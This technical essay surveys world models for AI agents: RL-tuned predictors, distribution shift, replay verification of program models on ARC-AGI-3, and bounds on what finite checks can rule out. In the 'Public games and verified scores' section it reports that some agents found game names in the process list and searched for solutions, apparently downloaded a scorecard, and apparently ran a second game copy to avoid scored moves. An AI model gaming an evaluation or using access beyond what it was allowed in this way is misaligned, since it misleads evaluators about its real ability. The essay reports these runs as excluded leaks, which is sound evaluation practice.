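| Model | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 11.98% | 0.08% | 7.11% |
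| After fine-tuning | 38.88% | 24.21% | 32.87% |
| Then RL, exact-match reward | 73.57% | 33.14% | 57.01% |
| Then RL, detailed reward | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| GPT-4 | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

The small model nearly matches the overall score of GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023, but it is far behind on transitions that change the state. The percentages imply that about 59% of the test transitions leave the state unchanged. Gains on these unchanged transitions account for roughly 26 of the 30 points that reinforcement learning with the detailed reward added.

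On web pages, the reward was F1 over the changed page elements, which uses the same formula as Token F1 but counts an element only if it matches exactly. The score rose from 49.9% to 65.1%, and an agent that chose its actions with the model completed 14.3% of its tasks instead of 12.1%. These results are less reliable because the test set contained roughly 70 examples, 1% of about 7,000, and was also used to choose which version of the model the agent would use.

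They also trained a video model of a robot arm that predicts seven frames ahead. Before reinforcement learning, 48.6% of its predictions were repetitive. About a fifth of the tokens in each frame are the same as in the frame before, so copying is an easy way to increase likelihood. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning cut the repetition rate to 9.9% and the squared error from 0.659 to 0.486 (in hundredths). Resampling from the original model until its prediction was not repetitive reduced the error only to 0.593, so most of the reduction from reinforcement learning came from something other than removing repetition.

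When outcomes are random, rewarding accuracy favors a model that always predicts the most likely outcome. For the door that opens 70% of the time, a model that predicts "open" 70% of the time is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always predicts "open" is right with probability 0.7, so it gets more reward, but its predictions no longer show the 30% risk of a closed door. Maximum likelihood would have kept that 30% in the predictions. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

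Such a loss of variety might explain another of Wu and colleagues' results. A single prediction from the video model after reinforcement learning beat the best of five from the original model. When each model made 100 predictions, the original's best was better. They also trained five versions of the model, each on a different image measure. Each version generally did best on the measure it was trained on, so some of the improvement is specific to the chosen measure.

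### Whose data the model learns from

None of these losses can make up for transitions that are missing from the data. When Wu and colleagues used their video model to evaluate robots picking up objects, it often predicted a successful grasp even when the arm was still some distance from the object. The recordings came from expert-level operation and lacked failed grasps.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much such gaps can cost. Their example is a helicopter model fitted to flights near an expert's path. A planner uses the model to produce a new policy, which flies somewhere else, where the model is poor. They measure performance by total discounted cost, J, so lower is better. For the planned policy π̂ and any other policy π′, they prove that

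J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½(c_π̂ + c_π′) · H · ε

Here ε_plan is how much better π′ is than π̂ according to the model, and ε is the model's average error on the training distribution. The error for a state-action pair is the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next state, summed over those states. H equals γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of possible costs per step. The mismatch c_π is the largest ratio of how often π visits a state-action pair to how often that pair occurs in the training distribution.

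With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 90. Let ε be 0.01. If both policies visit the same pairs as the data in the same proportions, both mismatches are 1 and the last term is 0.9. If the new policy instead spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.2% of the data, its mismatch is 100 and the last term is about 45. Since the total cost can never exceed 10, the guarantee is then useless, even though the measured error hasn't changed. For the grid agent, the mismatch is infinite, because its plan includes a move into the centre cell that never occurs in its data.

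The bound is a worst case, but Ross and Bagnell show that some systems reach it exactly. They also explain why planning tends to make the problem worse: if the model underestimates the cost of a rarely visited region, the planner is more likely to choose actions that lead there. Sampling every state and action equally would limit the mismatch, but the bound would then grow with the number of states and actions. This growth is tolerable for a grid with 15 cells and four actions, but not for camera images.

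Their remedy is to collect data from the policy that the model produces. In each round, the agent

1. plans with the current model to get a policy;
2. draws half of its new transitions from running that policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's demonstrations;
3. adds them to all the earlier data and refits the model.

Ross and Bagnell prove their guarantee by treating the rounds as an online learning problem, in which the learner picks a model before seeing the next batch of data. A "no-regret" learner has an average loss that approaches, over many rounds, that of the best single model in hindsight. If some model can fit all the collected data well, the models the learner used must also have predicted well, on average, on the batches that followed. Half of each batch came from the policy planned with that round's model, so the models were accurate where their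 own policies went. The mismatch c_π̂ therefore no longer appears in the guarantee. The exploration half is still necessary, because if a model is wrong about a good route, every policy could avoid that route and the error would never appear in the data.

Later systems use the same idea. *World-VLA-Loop*, a preprint by Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), trains a robot's policy inside a video world model. As the policy improves, it makes different mistakes, which the world model may not have learned to predict. *World-VLA-Loop* therefore runs each new policy on the real task, records its successes and near misses, and fine-tunes the world model on them. Training in the first world model raised success rates on two real-robot tasks by 23.4 and 13.3 percentage points. A second round added 13.3 points on average, though that round included more policy training as well as new data.

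*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* tests a world model without such updates. In its method, WM-PPO, the policy proposes four actions at each step, the world model predicts what each would lead to, and a separate critic network estimates the chance of eventual success from each predicted outcome. Training then makes the preferred action more likely. Normally, the world model also trains on the latest transitions in every iteration. In one ScienceWorld run, the researchers froze it after its initial training and compared that run with three otherwise similar ones in which the updates continued.

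| Iterations | Exact predictions, updated model | Exact predictions, frozen model | Endings predicted, updated model | Endings predicted, frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–24 | 84% | 81% | 74% | 51% |
| 25–36 | 86% | 80% | 73% | 52% |
| 37–48 | 86% | 74% | 74% | 50% |
| 49–60 | 85% | 68% | 75% | 49% |

The frozen model's parameters didn't change, so its fall from 81% to 68% must come from a change in the steps the policy took. This fall directly measures distribution shift, though only in a single run from one team's preprint. The policy trained with the frozen model also finished with a lower success rate, 38.7% compared with an average of 47.2%.

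The gap between the two models is harder to interpret because the updated models trained on more data as well as newer data. Both kinds of model started with 10,291 transitions, and the updated models received roughly 130,000 more. Comparing them with a model trained on just as many extra transitions from the original policy would show how much of the benefit came from the data being current.

### Better predictions or easier situations

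The steady 84–86% has another possible explanation. The researchers scored each model on the steps its own policy took. If the policy learns to avoid situations that the model predicts badly, the measured error falls without the model learning anything.

Measured accuracy can rise without any improvement in the model, even if the agent isn't deliberately avoiding observations that are hard to predict. WM-PPO also tested a world model on ALFWorld's household tasks. The model predicted 99.7% of observations exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when they revealed new objects. A policy that gets better at finding things will open fewer unfamiliar cupboards. If 10% of all steps shifted from revealing new objects to producing observations that followed from earlier ones, the same model's accuracy would rise by 7.4 percentage points. Rewarding an agent for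 visiting states with high prediction error, as some exploration methods do, would instead raise the measured error.

A fixed reference set can separate the two causes. Consider a robot that moves through corridors and up stairs. At first, it spends 20% of its steps on stairs, and its model is wrong on 5% of corridor steps and 40% of stair steps. The measured error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. The reference set holds 100 corridor transitions and 100 stair transitions that never enter training. The model gets 45 of these 200 wrong, or 22.5%. After more training, the measured error has dropped to 6.4%, which could have happened in either of these ways:

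| | Steps on stairs | Corridor error | Stair error | Error on the robot's own steps | Error on the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 5% | 40% | 12% | 22.5% |
| The model improved | 20% | 3% | 20% | 6.4% | 11.5% |
| The policy avoids stairs | 4% | 5% | 40% | 6.4% | 22.5% |

The error on the robot's own steps is the same in both cases, but the reference error halves only when the model has improved.

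The model and the policy often change together. If the model improves as in the second row and the policy changes as in the third, the measured error falls by 8.3 points to 3.7%. Running the old model on the new policy's transitions gives 6.4%, which attributes 5.6 points of the fall to the change of policy and 2.7 to the better model. Running the new model on the old policy's transitions instead attributes 5.6 points to the better model and 2.7 to the change of policy. Part of the fall therefore belongs to neither cause alone, and reporting all four combinations of model and policy is clearer than reporting a single split. For the ScienceWorld runs, the equivalent test would be to score the frozen model on the steps recorded in the other three runs.

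The reference set must not be used for any decision about the model, including which version to keep. It also becomes less relevant as the policy changes, because transitions from early policies provide little information about states that only later policies reach. To address this, an agent can set aside a small part of each round's data and test every new model on all the parts set aside so far. If the error rises on an old part, the model has forgotten some of what it learned about the states in that part, which is harmless only if no future plan leads back to them.

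## Checking a program model by replaying the record

Several agents that write their own world models as programs now check them by replay verification, which runs the program on the recorded actions and compares its output with the recorded observations. In a deterministic game, a correct program must reproduce every observation, so a single wrong cell means that something in the program is wrong or missing. This standard is too strict for most neural models, whose error falls gradually during training but rarely reaches zero.

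### From WorldCoder to ARC-AGI-3

Rodionov's agents for ARC-AGI-3 build on two systems from 2024. WorldCoder revises its Python program when the program does not match a transition the agent has collected, and plans with the revised program. Code World Models, by Nicola Dainese and colleagues, works offline. It guides a language model in writing and repairing programs with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of candidates and concentrates on the branches that have scored best so far.

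ARC-AGI-3 suits this approach because each observation is a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours, the games are deterministic, and every real action counts against the player, whereas replaying old actions inside a program doesn't. Several teams arrived at similar designs in 2026. In *Tycho*, a preprint about their own agent, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) describe two others. DreamTeam assigns modelling, probing and planning to specialist agents. OPINE-World accepts only programs that replay the record exactly, and explores by looking for types of object that its program doesn't yet explain.

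The benchmark's score is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes the level in a actions, then

level score = min(115, 100 × (h/a)²)

and an uncompleted level scores 0. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level n has weight n, and it can't exceed the percentage of the total weight that the agent completed. An agent that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 gets only 25 points, so experiments in the real game are expensive.

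ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave some reason to expect replay to help. The foundation, which is behind the benchmark, reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but didn't turn this into a general rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it should turn the container and then pour to copy the target. The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones such as Breakout. In a third kind of failure, Opus 4.7 cleared a level in 37 actions using the incorrect hypothesis that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the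 next level, which required the real rule.

Replay could have exposed the teleporting theory if the theory mispredicted the result of at least one recorded click. It would have helped less in the paint game, where the model understood both effects but not how to use them. The analysis didn't test any remedy. For GPT-5.5, it also relied on runs in a special mode, because the standard test did not return the model's reasoning.

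### How the verifier works

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), a second single-author preprint, describes the verifier in detail. The coding agent must write four pieces of Python with fixed inputs and outputs. An engine takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a status of "running", "level completed" or "game over". A second function builds the starting state from the level's first frame. A renderer turns a state into a frame, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions that completes the level.

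The verifier then goes through every recorded attempt, from level 1 up to the current level:

1. It builds the starting state of the attempt.
2. It renders that state and requires all 4,096 cells to match the recorded first frame.
3. It gives the engine the next recorded action and compares the predicted status with the recorded one.
4. If the level is still running, it renders the new state and again requires every cell to match.
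5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, starting from the engine's own new state, until the recorded attempt ends.

The agent examines any mismatches, revises the code and runs the verifier again. The verifier checks only the settled frame after each move, so the program doesn't have to reproduce the animation frames in between, though the agent can study them for clues.

Because the engine continues from its own state, this is a rollout test, and one mistake can cause many mismatches. Suppose the grid agent from the first example replays its record using the program that lacks the barrier. On the second move right, the program puts the agent in the centre cell, while the recorded agent stays in the second column. If the next recorded move is up, the prediction will still be one column off, even though the program handles "up" correctly. The first mismatch is therefore the most useful for finding the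 bug. Tycho, the system by Lehmann and colleagues, has a verifier that reports the first divergence and exactly how the predicted and observed frames differ.

Rebuilding the state from each recorded frame would stop errors from carrying over, but it would also discard anything the frame doesn't show. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of a scrolling level in which two identical frames come from different places and lead to different results when the player moves right. A program must track how far the view has scrolled to predict both results.

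A program could pass the replay test by storing the recorded frames and playing them back. Rodionov's prompt forbids this. The engine and renderer may not load any real observations, and the function that builds the starting state may use only the first frame. If a level extends beyond the screen, however, the agent may piece together a map from all its attempts and save it. When the program reproduces terrain from such a map, the match shows only that it stored the terrain correctly.

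The controller, a small program that runs the session and sends the prompts, does not inspect the agent's code, so following these rules is up to the agent. The prompt also tells the agent to run the verifier after every change to the model, but nothing forces the agent to do so or prevents it from acting on a model that has failed.

### Patches and live checks

Under an exact-match rule, a useful model can fail forever because of one decorative cell that the agent can't explain. Rodionov therefore allows an override hook, a function that corrects particular cells in particular frames during verification. The hook must not contain game rules. The verifier prints a warning whenever the hook changes a frame. In the prompt, these corrections are called "modeling debt", meaning that the program still lacks some rule, object or hidden variable. The agent can keep using the model in the meantime.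 A pass with many corrections is much weaker evidence than a pass with none, so replay results should be reported with the number of corrections.

Tycho handles the same problem by letting the renderer mark a cell as unknown. Its verifier ignores unknown cells and reports coverage separately. On one level of a maze game, the program marked some cells as unknown in the row that displays the remaining moves, which reduced its coverage to 98%. It still found a 13-action route to the goal, and the agent's moves matched that route to the end.

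Rodionov's agents also have a verifier for the planner. For each completed level, it runs the planner and checks that the resulting actions complete the level inside the model. The verifier can detect a broken planner but not an error in the model, because it tests the actions only inside that model.

The agent has to play a new plan to test it against the real game. The first agent, from May 2026, had instructions to send its moves through the plan executor as early as possible and to treat the first wrong frame as a modelling error that it must fix before continuing. Rodionov acknowledges that the agent could bypass the executor because it had direct access to the game. The July agent with verification still had the executor among its files, but none of its prompts mentioned it. The July results therefore concern replaying recorded play, and they provide little evidence about the value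 of checking each prediction during play.

### The July 2026 ablation

On the 25 public games, the May agent scored 58.12 with GPT-5.5 and 41.29 with GPT-5.4, both at high reasoning effort. It completed 15 and 8 games respectively. These totals could not show which parts of the agent mattered, so Rodionov ran an ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a system with and without particular parts. He built four versions of a simpler agent:

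- The textual version keeps a written description of the game's rules.
- The executable version also keeps a Python model and a planner, organized however it likes.
- The simplification version adds regular prompts to simplify the model and planner.
- The verification version adds the fixed interfaces, code templates, verifiers and the requirement to reproduce every frame.

All four versions could write and run short pieces of code, but the textual agent did not have to maintain a program of the whole game. Each version played each game once with each model at two levels of effort.

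| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Token cost of verification relative to textual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | 1.82 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | 2.09 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | 3.25 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | 3.26 times |

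The token cost weights cached input, new input and output by their relative prices. Verification had the highest score in all four settings, but its lead over simplification ranged from 0.62 to 8.56 points. Requiring a program without a verifier lowered the score in three of the four settings. Writing the model as code apparently doesn't help much unless the agent also benefits from running it. Rodionov suggests that the unconstrained program diverted effort from solving the game.

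Increasing reasoning effort raised the score more per additional token than adding verification did. Moving the textual agent with GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort raised its score by 13.66 points and its token use by 8%. Switching from the textual to the verification version at high effort raised the score by 6.79 points and more than tripled token use. The pattern was the same but weaker with GPT-5.4.

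The simplification prompts are a rough substitute for minimum description length, the principle of preferring the model that, together with the data it leaves unexplained, takes the fewest bits to write down, though the system doesn't count bits. Early in a game, the controller sends one short prompt each time the agent hands back control. Later it sends four in a row. The first three are instructions to remove distinctions that the evidence doesn't require, replace special cases with shared rules and reconsider the game's basic concepts. For example, the agent might replace separate rules for pushing red and blue blocks with one rule for pushing blocks of any colour. The fourth is an instruction to tidy up the planner.

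The simplification version scored between 3.39 and 8.38 points higher than the executable version in three settings, but 2.94 points lower in the weakest one, GPT-5.4 at high effort. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might damage a model that was still being developed. A verifier should limit such damage by immediately detecting when a simpler program no longer fits the record. The verification version did have its largest lead over simplification in that weakest setting, but it also had ready-made templates and interfaces, which may have been just as useful to a weak agent. No version had verification without simplification, or fixed interfaces without replay, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

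### How much the ranking can support

The scores for individual games vary far more than the averages. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification version beat the textual version on 10 games, lost on 10 and tied on 5. Its average lead was 2.27 points, with a standard error of about 7.5 points across games. The results were clearer at high effort, where it won on 18 games, lost on 5 and tied on 2.

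On one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 scored 4.76 at extra-high effort, although it scored 85.93 at high effort and 100 with GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort. The textual version scored 90.56 on that game at extra-high effort, so this one run reduced verification's average lead by about 3.4 points. Rodionov calls the failure "tunnel vision". In another run, which he discarded because a computer restarted partway through the set, the verification agent took 1,008 actions on a level with a human baseline of 61. Replay can show an agent that its program disagrees with the record, but the agent may then keep patching a mistaken idea instead of looking for a different one.

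Rodionov later restored a prompt for such cases. If an agent has taken more than 50 additional actions on a level and the attempt fails, the controller prompts the agent to consider what it may have overlooked and to make a different plan. The score with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort rose from 74.78 to 82.01. But he sped up the game software at the same time and ran the new version only once, so the prompt may not account for the whole increase.

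Verification ranked first in all four settings, which is better evidence for it than any single margin. If the four versions were equally good and the settings were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The settings aren't fully independent, since they use the same 25 games, and a version that happens to suit a few of those games could benefit in every setting. The result supports the verification package on these games but doesn't establish how much of the benefit comes from replay.

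A follow-up with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared only the textual and verification versions, both with the extra prompt. At extra-high effort, the verification agent scored 98.97 and completed all 183 levels, while the textual agent scored 92.34 and left five levels unfinished. At maximum effort, both completed every level, and the verification agent scored 98.77 to the textual agent's 95.97. The verification agent took 7,758 actions and the textual agent 10,111, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. The verification agent used 3.4 times as many tokens. A strong enough model therefore no longer needed replay verification to finish the public games, though it took fewer actions with it.

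### Public games and verified scores

The results above come from games that became public before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so the models' training data may have included descriptions or solutions of the games. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark from the agents, but a model could still recognize a game from its appearance.

Earlier versions of Rodionov's setup had more direct leaks. He found that an agent could recover a game's name from the list of running processes and then search the web for solutions. One agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material. Another appears to have started a second copy of the game, which would have let it try moves without using up scored actions. A second copy of the game is a perfect world model, so an agent that has one doesn't need to learn its own. Rodionov fixed these leaks and left the affected runs out of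 his results.

ARC Prize keeps other games private for verified testing. In spring 2026, it measured 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on semi-private games, using its standard harness, the software that supplies a model with observations, memory and tools. Rodionov's much higher scores, up to 98.97, came from a custom harness and easier, public games. They therefore can't be ranked against ARC Prize's verified scores, and the gap doesn't measure what a world model adds. Lehmann and colleagues report a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.8, which has an official score of 1.5 but scored 88.49 on the public games inside their own agent. They caution that this gap doesn't measure the effect of any single component.

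### A perfect replay after the last repair

Rodionov's ablation measured how well the agents played, but not how accurate their programs were during the games. Lehmann and colleagues measured both. They also closely studied one game in which Tycho, using GPT-5.6 Sol, won all seven levels in 478 actions. During that game, the acting agent called a separate model-building agent 38 times, and the final program was 1,319 lines long.

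Lehmann and colleagues replayed the last, successful attempt at each level through this final program, which passed on all 394 graded transitions. Tycho grades a transition only if the frame changed or the program predicted a change, so a program can't raise its score by correctly predicting that nothing happens. The 394 exclude 74 transitions from three abandoned attempts.

This result describes the program after its last repair. It doesn't measure how accurate the program was when the agent chose each action, because the builder had used many of the same transitions to correct it. For example, the player carries a three-by-three pattern, which the program stores as a number with one binary digit per cell. On level 3, touching a certain object changed pattern 179 into pattern 461. The object displayed pattern 282, and 179 + 282 = 461, so the agent proposed in its notes that the object adds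 its number to the player's. Addition fitted everything seen so far. On level 4, it predicted 231 (461 + 282, minus 512 because the largest nine-digit binary number is 511), but the game produced 413. After more contacts on levels 5 and 6, the builder settled on a lookup table. The final program therefore replays the level 4 contact correctly, although the addition rule had failed on it.

Lehmann and colleagues also compared the program with the game's source code. Many rules matched, including the lookup table, which gives the right result for every pattern that can occur. The program had no rule for running out of moves and losing a life, which never happened in the replayed attempts. On the first level, the real game doesn't count a move if touching an object makes the carried pattern match the target. On any level that starts without refills, the program instead doesn't count any move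 that makes new contact with the rotating object. Both rules fit the replayed transitions, and replay can't rule out all such alternatives.

Lehmann and colleagues used the prequential approach, scoring the version of the program that existed before each action to find out how accurate it was at the time. They tested three ways of maintaining a model, all with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games. In the first, a single agent plays and edits the program. In the second, the playing agent decides when to call a builder. In the third, the automatic version, the system calls the builder whenever verification fails, at new levels, and after fatal attempts.

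| Who maintains the program | Right before the action | Same, counting missing programs as wrong | Right at the end of the run | RHAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The playing agent | 13.9% | 12.4% | 22.24% | 85.36 |
| A builder, on request | 16.2% | 13.5% | 45.56% | 88.49 |
| A builder, automatically | 88.1% | 45.5% | 99.97% | 83.07 |

An agent that kept no program scored 79.07. The end-of-run figures exclude games that hit a spending limit, so the columns don't cover exactly the same transitions, but the differences are too large for this to be the main explanation. Automatic repair ended with a replay accuracy of 99.97%, but a working prediction existed before the agent acted for only 52.0% of actions. Of the graded predictions, 88.1% were right, and this falls to 45.5% if missing predictions count as wrong. Someone who saw only the final figure would greatly overestimate how much reliable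 advice the agent had while playing.

The automatic version had the most accurate programs but the lowest score of the three. This is weak evidence that accuracy did harm. Each version played each game once, and when Lehmann and colleagues resampled the games, the 95% interval for the difference between on-request and automatic repair ran from −6.73 to 16.44 points. Automatic repair also made 1,192 builder calls, compared with 147 on request, and five of its games stopped when they reached the limit on language model calls. Constant repair may therefore explain some of its lost points.

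Two later runs with the on-request version show more clearly that an agent can score high without an accurate final program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100, but GPT-5.6 Sol's final programs matched 99.49% of graded transitions, while those of Opus 5, which used fewer actions, matched only 70.26%.

A program can also replay the record accurately without including the correct goal. In one game, the on-request builder repeatedly reported a program that reproduced every observed move, but no level had ended yet, so the record contained no example of success. The agents guessed the goal from symbols on the screen, and each guess gave them a plan that worked inside the program. The agent carried out several of these plans and completed no levels in 314 actions. Comparing predicted and recorded statuses can rule out a wrong guess after the agent carries out the plan, because the program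 predicts a completed level but the game continues. Each test uses actions in the real game, though, and ruling out one guess doesn't identify the right one.

### Choosing a program on held-out transitions

The ARC-AGI-3 agents verify a program on the same transitions they used to write it. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, held some transitions back. From logged play, a language model wrote Python models of four Atari games. They ran each candidate program M on held-out transitions and kept the one with the highest score:

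score = the share of held-out transitions (s, a, s′) for which φ(M(s, a)) = φ(s′)

Here φ picks out the player's exact position on the screen. The test is one-step, since every prediction starts from a recorded state, and it scores only the player. Dong and colleagues justify leaving out other objects by saying that those on fixed routes are easier to predict and that the player's position is what varies with the chosen action. But in Assault, one of their games, enemy ships weave from side to side to avoid being shot, and a program that always predicted the wrong direction for them could still get a perfect score.

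Holding transitions back prevents a program from passing by memorizing the answers, but choosing the candidate with the highest score makes that score too high as an estimate of its accuracy. Suppose ten programs each have a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors are independent. On 100 held-out transitions, a program's score will typically be about 5 percentage points above or below 50%, and the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. Measuring the winner fairly requires testing it on transitions that weren't used to choose it.

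Dong and colleagues also tested their chosen programs on a session of random play that they had not used to write them. Mind-Studio predicted the player's position better than PoE-World, an earlier system that combines many small programs, on three of the four games, and worse on Alien. For actions that a planner chose in Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio predicted the player's exact position eight frames later 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, and the agent reached five of eight subgoals. PoE-World ran with Dong and colleagues' planner because its own took too long, so the comparison tests its predictions but not its full design.

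An ARC-AGI-3 agent has little data to hold back for testing, because it must take an action to get each new transition. It could instead test each program on the next attempt before using that attempt for repairs. The plan executor already makes the necessary comparisons, so the agent would only have to record both successes and failures, along with the version of the program that made each prediction.

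## What a finite check can and cannot rule out

The grid agent stayed in the two left-hand columns while it was recording, so its 40 transitions fit any arrangement of barriers in the other three columns. Those three columns have nine cells in total. One is the goal, and each of the other eight could be open or blocked, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible maps.

Evidence sometimes doesn't settle which theory is true, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a precise version of the problem for a missing rule. If two models are identical except that one lacks a rule, and no recorded episode triggers that rule, both make the same predictions on the whole record. Any score computed from those predictions is therefore the same too. A reason to prefer one model has to come from elsewhere,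 such as a written rulebook or a general preference for simple models.

### The chance of missing a rule

Suppose a rule comes into play in a share r of episodes, and the check runs the model on N independent episodes. Each episode fails to trigger the rule with probability 1 − r, so the whole check misses it with probability

P(miss) = (1 − r)^N

In Aguilar Martín's main experiment, the chance r of seeing the rule in a given episode is 0.0253. The chance of not seeing it in 40 episodes is therefore 0.9747⁴⁰ = 0.36. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.9747 = 116.9 episodes, which rounds up to 117. When r is small, about 3/r episodes are enough for 95%.

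N counts independent episodes, not transitions. A game of 100 moves adds 100 transitions but gives only one chance to see a rule that applies only at the end. Testing every repaired version of a program on the same episodes doesn't increase N either. A perfect score on thousands of transitions can therefore include only a few dozen chances to find a particular fault.

An agent doesn't know which rule it is missing, so it can't look up r. It can still limit how often its model is wrong. Let μ be the probability that an episode contains at least one situation that the model gets wrong. If μ is greater than ε, the model passes all N episodes with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Setting that equal to δ gives, for a model that passes,

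μ ≤ ln(1/δ)/N, with confidence 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, forty episodes without an error give an upper bound of 7.5% on μ, and 2,000 give 0.15%. The bound assumes that the check detects every error that occurs in the sampled episodes and that the model was finished before sampling began. It doesn't apply to the ARC-AGI-3 agents' replay tests, because the agents wrote their programs from the same attempts that the tests replay.

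The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the test episodes. If those came from random play, it limits how often the model is wrong in random play, but a planner may play differently. If each move offers at most b choices and an episode has at most d moves, a planner can reach a given situation up to b^d times as often as a random player. For Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, b is 3 and d is 8, so the factor is 6,561. Aguilar Martín's 8,000 random games limit μ to 0.037% for random play, but multiplying by 6,561 gives more than 100%, so this calculation gives no useful limit for a planner. If a reference planner supplies half of the games instead, the same number of games limits μ to 0.075% for that planner's own play. Ross and Bagnell used the same half-and-half mixture to collect training data.

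A finite check can rule out every detectable error in a small enough game. Kuhn poker has three cards and 12 situations that a player can tell apart, and the rarest occurs in 8.3% of random games. The chance that 80 random games miss at least one of the 12 is at most 0.3%. Leduc poker has 576 such situations, and the rarest occurs in 0.035% of random games, so covering them all would take about 27,000 games.

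### A perfect score and a losing player

Aguilar Martín measured how much a missed rule harms play. A language model from the GPT-5.4 family received a game's rules and a sample of randomly played games, and wrote the game as a Python program. The model then repaired the program until the program reproduced every transition in the sample or the model ran out of attempts. A planner chose moves by running Monte Carlo tree search in the program, and played against the same planner using the true rules.

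He found no problem on three small games with complete rules: tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, a chess variant on a five-by-five board, and Trike, an abstract board game. Language models of two sizes wrote five programs for each game. Programs that passed the check were about as accurate on the positions their planners searched, with a difference of at most 0.8 percentage points. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, he checked all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect the search.

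To create a gap, he needed a rule that random players rarely trigger but skilled players often do. Such rules were hard to find. In Connect Four, the rules that mattered to a planner also decided 12% or more of random games, so a sample of 40 games would almost always include one that they decided. The chess variant was more suitable because skilled games last longer. Games stop after 100 moves, and 43% of the planner's games reached that limit, compared with 3% of random games. He added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces at the limit. It decided 76 of 3,000 random games, which is the 2.53% used above. He estimates that it decides about half of skilled games, but that looks too high because only 28% of skilled games reached the limit in another of his measurements.

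He isolated the effect of the missing rule by using a hand-written copy of the game without the tiebreak. This model has perfect transition accuracy on any sample in which the tiebreak never decides a game. Over 2,400 games, a player using this model won 0.404 of the available points, counting a draw as half a win. A player with the complete rules scored 0.495 against the same opponent, a difference of 0.091 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.117). Fewer than 1% of the positions visited involve the missing rule, so errors on them barely affect an average over positions, just as errors on the few screen cells that change barely affect an average over all cells.

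He then repeated the test with programs that the smaller GPT-5.4 model had written, 20 from rules without the tiebreak and 20 from complete rules.

| Rules given to the language model | Programs that passed | Share of points won | Cost in play (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tiebreak | 9 of 20 | 0.345 | 0.154 (0.135 to 0.173) |
| Complete | 20 of 20 | 0.471 | 0.024 (0.000 to 0.047) |

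The check rejected all ten programs whose samples included a game decided by the tiebreak. The other ten samples had no such game. Nine of those programs passed, and one failed because it got the ordinary rules wrong. The formula predicts that about 7 of 20 samples of 40 games would have no game decided by the tiebreak, and 10 is within the range of chance. The loss is higher than 0.091 probably because these programs had other mistakes too.

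Multiplying the cost by the chance of a miss gives the expected loss from relying on the check:

expected loss = cost in play × (1 − r)^N

With a loss of 0.091 points per game and a sample of 40 games, this comes to 0.033 points per game. The second factor changes quickly with r. When Aguilar Martín shortened the game to 60 moves, the tiebreak decided 10.7% of random games, and a sample of 40 would miss it only 1% of the time. With a limit of 140 moves, it decided 0.67% of them, and the chance of a miss rose to 77%. He treats the loss as constant across these versions, which his data support only roughly, but he proves that it can't exceed the probability that the planner's search reaches a situation that the model gets wrong.

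### When more examples do not help

An agent that finds a mismatch can add it to the record and try to repair the model. Aguilar Martín tried this in several ways for the missing tiebreak, including one similar to Ross and Bagnell's remedy of adding data from the current program's own play.

| Examples of the tiebreak | Accuracy on the check | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.28 |
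| About 2, from skilled games | 0.9996 | 0.28 |
| 3 to 11, added over three rounds of play | 0.994 to 0.997, with one collapse to 0 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| 54, from real games | 0.959 | 0.35 (small model), 0.42 (large) |
| 120, from invented positions | 0.916 (small), 0.004 (large) | 0.35 (small), 0.05 (large) |
| 120, with the complete rules | 1.000 | 0.53 |

Only the programs written from the complete rules contained the tiebreak. Each result comes from very few programs and 30 or 40 games per program, so the differences in points won mean little. The invented positions could never arise in a real game, and trying to fit them broke parts of the large model's program that had been correct.

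In a bigger test, the two models wrote 120 programs from samples that began with 40, 120 or 200 games. All 120 programs lacked the tiebreak, although a set of 200 games includes an example of it more than 99% of the time. Aguilar Martín then found that his error messages never showed the correct values, so he fixed them and had the models write 12 more programs. These also lacked the tiebreak, even though nine got almost everything else right.

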